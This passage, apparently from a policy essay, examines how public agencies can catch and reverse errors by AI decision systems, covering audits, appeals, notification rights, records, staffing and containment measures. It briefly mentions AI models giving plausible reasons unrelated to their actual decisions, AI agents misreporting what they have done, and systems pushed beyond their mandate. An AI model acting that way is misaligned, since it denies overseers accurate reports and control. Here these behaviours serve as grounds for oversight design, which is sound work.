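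Expertise seems to help people avoid relying too much on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people over-relied on AI and four in which they didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on work that suited them. That is encouraging for caseworkers, but experts can still be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that some judges make better predictions than the algorithm that advises them, so forcing every judge to follow it would override good judgement as well as bad.

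People also disagree with one another. The law students who prepared the Los Angeles audit worked from written guidelines and spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. Two of them still reached different answers in 12% of cases on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. In the hiring and lending experiment, Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality, so an applicant's chances depended on who read the file. A single AI system would treat similar cases more consistently, but it would also be more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

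### Why appeals can't measure errors

An appeal reaches the institution only if somebody suspects a mistake and has the energy to challenge it. Suppose an agency's system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, half of those claimants suspect a mistake, and a fifth of those who suspect one appeal. These claimants file 100 appeals. The agency then has a language model write its refusal letters, which are so fluent and specific that only a quarter of the claimants suspect a mistake. Their appeals fall to 50, and the agency may think the system has improved, although it still wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year.

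In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued by debt collectors respond to the court at all, so a count of objections would have missed most of the wrong judgments. Worledge and colleagues found them because they chose cases without regard to whether anybody had complained. A random audit also shows how uncertain its own result is. If auditors check 400 randomly chosen decisions and find errors in 5%, the likely range for the true rate is

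0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 3% to 7%.

Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. If a mistake affects one decision in 500, an audit of 400 decisions has a 45% chance (0.998⁴⁰⁰) of missing it. An appeal may expose the mistake sooner, because the person affected knows her own circumstances. Institutions therefore need both audits and appeals, and auditors should take extra samples from small groups, such as people who receive an unusual allowance.

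Once someone has found an error, it is easier to correct throughout an AI system than across a large staff. If one of a thousand officials misreads a rule, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how she decides the next. Caputo points out that correcting a shared system changes every later case. But the agency has to correct the system as well as the individual case. Australia failed to do this for years while tribunals were cancelling individual Robodebt debts.

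AI could also make appeals easier to bring. Caputo suggests replacing standard refusal letters with individual explanations. A claimant might learn that her medical evidence didn't show she was unfit for desk work, and what further evidence she would need. But a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An auditor can check whether the cited evidence exists, then change the fact given as decisive and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. Human officials can also write reasons that hide their real ones, but an auditor can't rerun their decisions to check.

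### A duty to tell people is not a right to know

An affected person can't challenge the use of AI if she doesn't know about it. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes in its guidance on human oversight that people are not always aware of automated decisions about them (EDPS, 2025). Governments can require agencies to tell people, but such a requirement may not give those people a right they can enforce.

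In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in North Carolina by reading 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states and interviewing nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's agencies must inventory and monitor their AI systems and notify people whom a system may affect. But the document that imposes the notification duty expressly creates no enforceable right, so a claimant can't use it to make an agency notify her.

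The state's AI roadmap, released in July 2026, recommends further measures: a public feedback channel (December 2026), disclosure of AI use in benefits eligibility (March 2027) and staff to whom people can take concerns (December 2027). It also commits the state to leaving final benefits decisions to people. All of this was still advice in September, when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. They found no rule in force that gave residents a specific right to challenge or correct an AI-assisted decision by the state.

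Residents do have older rights. Someone refused public assistance can see her case file and appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. These appeals may well correct a wrong refusal even if nobody mentions AI. But if she doesn't know a model was involved, she has little reason to ask whether it made the same mistake in other cases.

Gaikwad and colleagues call the pattern "visibility-first governance", because the state learns about its systems before residents can do anything about them. This is partly for practical reasons: a governor can order agencies to list their systems, but a new right to sue needs the legislature, and council members also described overstretched staff. The legislature has acted against individual offenders, for example by letting a person shown in AI-made sexual images sue whoever distributed them. The study focuses on one state and examines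 rules instead of following claimants, so it can't show how many people the missing rights have harmed.

The US federal government has weakened its safeguards. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, its 2024 rules for agencies included notice, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. The replacement rules of April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

EU law gives people a stronger starting point because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants them a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing. The right has exceptions, and how much it protects people depends largely on whether a caseworker who approves every recommendation counts as a human decision-maker.

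The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) summarises Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and to "disregard, override, or reverse" its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's mention of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. But the professionals who followed a discriminatory AI knew about its bias and had the power to override it, so giving overseers that power and warning them may not be enough.

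Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a claimant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and her own country's law.

### Switching a system off doesn't undo its decisions

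*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes layers of oversight for a system that evaluates job applicants and makes more transcription errors for some of them than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. People who monitor the whole system or check its fairness can stop the evaluations altogether. These powers protect later applicants, but someone the system rejected last month is still without the job, which the employer has probably given to somebody else.

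Undoing a decision can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a council's system wrongly moves one family down the waiting list for housing, another family gets the flat. By the time anybody discovers the mistake, the second family may have children in the local school. The council can give the first family the next flat, but it can't undo the year that family spent in a hostel.

Caputo warns that a court that cancels every decision made by a faulty system could affect millions of people, including many whose cases were decided correctly, and overwhelm the agency with work. The court might instead leave the decisions in place while the agency corrects them. But if the system has been systematically refusing eligible people, Caputo thinks the court may have to cancel the decisions anyway.

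The work needed to repair a failure depends heavily on records. The benefits system with the false sentence in its policy document made 450,000 decisions in 90 days, 9,000 of them wrong. If the records don't show which decisions relied on that sentence, staff have to reopen all 450,000. At half an hour each, that takes 225,000 hours, or about 140 people working for a year. If staff can search for the claimants who received the training allowance, they have to reopen only 9,000 files, which three people could do in about a year.

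Records can disappear without anyone intending it. A system might replace a claimant's stated income with its own estimate and keep no record of what she wrote. The supplier might also withdraw the model, so that nobody can rerun old cases to see what it would have decided with the right information. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a log of every change to a model and its data. If an agency starts this log before a failure, an AI system's decisions could be easier to reverse than those of a human office, where a retired caseworker may not remember why she refused a claim in 2019.

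An institution also needs people who know how to do the work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2025 that an "AI boom" would partly make up for deep staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* reports the congressional audit office's 2026 finding that the cuts had also removed the people who were supposed to make the AI work.

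The IRS's research division, one of the agency's heaviest users of AI, lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff, and the office paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The procurement office shrank by more than 40% in about a month, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contractors. Officials had not identified the skills they were missing or made a plan to replace them.

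Losing staff can also make the AI worse. FedScoop reports a concern at the IRS that fewer human audits would leave less data to train the models that choose which tax returns to audit. One official said the agency might shelve such a model because nobody would be left to carry out the audits. The audit office was examining whether the IRS could build and supervise AI, not whether it could undo wrong decisions, but both would take much the same knowledge of the system, the contracts and the tax rules.

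Once its staff have gone, an agency may be unable to switch off a system it knows is faulty. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 claims a day and an official can decide 25, so the work once took 200 officials, and the agency has kept 20 of them. If it turns the system off for 30 days, they will decide 15,000 claims while another 135,000 pile up. A minister might reasonably prefer getting 2% of claims wrong to leaving 90% of claimants waiting. The agency still has the formal power to stop the system, but as Rost points out, that isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

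### Measures that contain a failure

Institutions can prepare for failures whose cause they haven't foreseen. Each of these measures stops some failures and misses others.

| Measure | Contains well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Faulty rules and bad tendencies present at launch | Later attacks; a hidden loyalty that nothing has triggered yet |
| Limits on decisions per day | Sudden failures that affect many cases | Slow errors that stay below the limit |
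| Delay before irreversible acts | Errors that the affected person can see and disprove | Errors that nobody knows to challenge |
| Records outside the system's control | Secret changes by insiders; lost evidence | Openly rigged criteria; harm done before anyone reads the records |
| A maintained manual service | Long shutdowns; pressure to keep a faulty system running | Mistakes that staff and system share |

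**A staged rollout** works best when the agency randomly chooses which claims the system decides. Suppose the system starts with 5% of claims, or 250 a day, and staff decide the rest. Staff refuse 20% of claims, while a faulty rule makes the system refuse 22%. After 30 days the system has decided 7,500 claims, and chance alone would rarely move its refusal rate by more than one percentage point, so the two-point difference would stand out. By then the system would have wrongly refused about 150 people.

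If the agency launched the system cautiously and then gave it every claim, it would lose this protection. Somebody could insert the false sentence a year later, when there were no human decisions left for comparison. The agency could instead permanently send a random 5% of claims to staff. The same comparison would then reveal the error after about a month and 2,850 wrong refusals, instead of 90 days and 9,000. The comparison would fail if the staff followed the same false sentence, so some of them should work from the law itself.

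**Limits on decisions per day.** A daily limit helps most when many decisions go wrong at once. If an attacker made the system refuse all 5,000 claims in a day, 4,000 of those refusals would be wrong. Requiring a person to check after 1,200 refusals would reduce the number of wrong refusals to about 960. But the false sentence adds only 100 refusals to the usual 1,000, so it would never trigger the limit. A recession might trigger it because more people would apply, and managers would then want to raise the limit. Rost describes how an emergency can push a capable system beyond its mandate, and how people are then likely to approve the extension because the system succeeded.

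**Delay.** A month's warning before a benefit stops gives a claimant time to find her payslips. It does little for people who can't understand the letter or never open it, and the 6% response rate in Los Angeles suggests that there may be many of them. Delay can also harm a hungry family that needs its first payment now, so an agency should delay taking money away but not paying it out. Paying without delay leaves the agency open to an attack that makes the system overpay, but a limit on total daily payments would contain such an attack better than a delay would.

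**Independent records** don't prevent wrong decisions. If an official openly writes criteria that only a friend's firm can meet, the records will be accurate and the contract will still go to the wrong firm. But records can reduce 140 years of repair work to three. The surrounding software should write them, because AI agents sometimes misreport what they have done. A different institution should keep them, because an insider who can change the rules may also be able to change the log.

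**A manual service.** Deciding the random 5% of claims by hand would keep ten officials in practice, a twentieth of the old staff. If the system failed, they could decide only 250 claims a day, so they would have to start with people about to lose their homes, but they could also train others. On an ordinary day they would look like an expensive way to do what the software does for almost nothing, so an agency that bought the software to save on salaries would be tempted to cut their jobs first.
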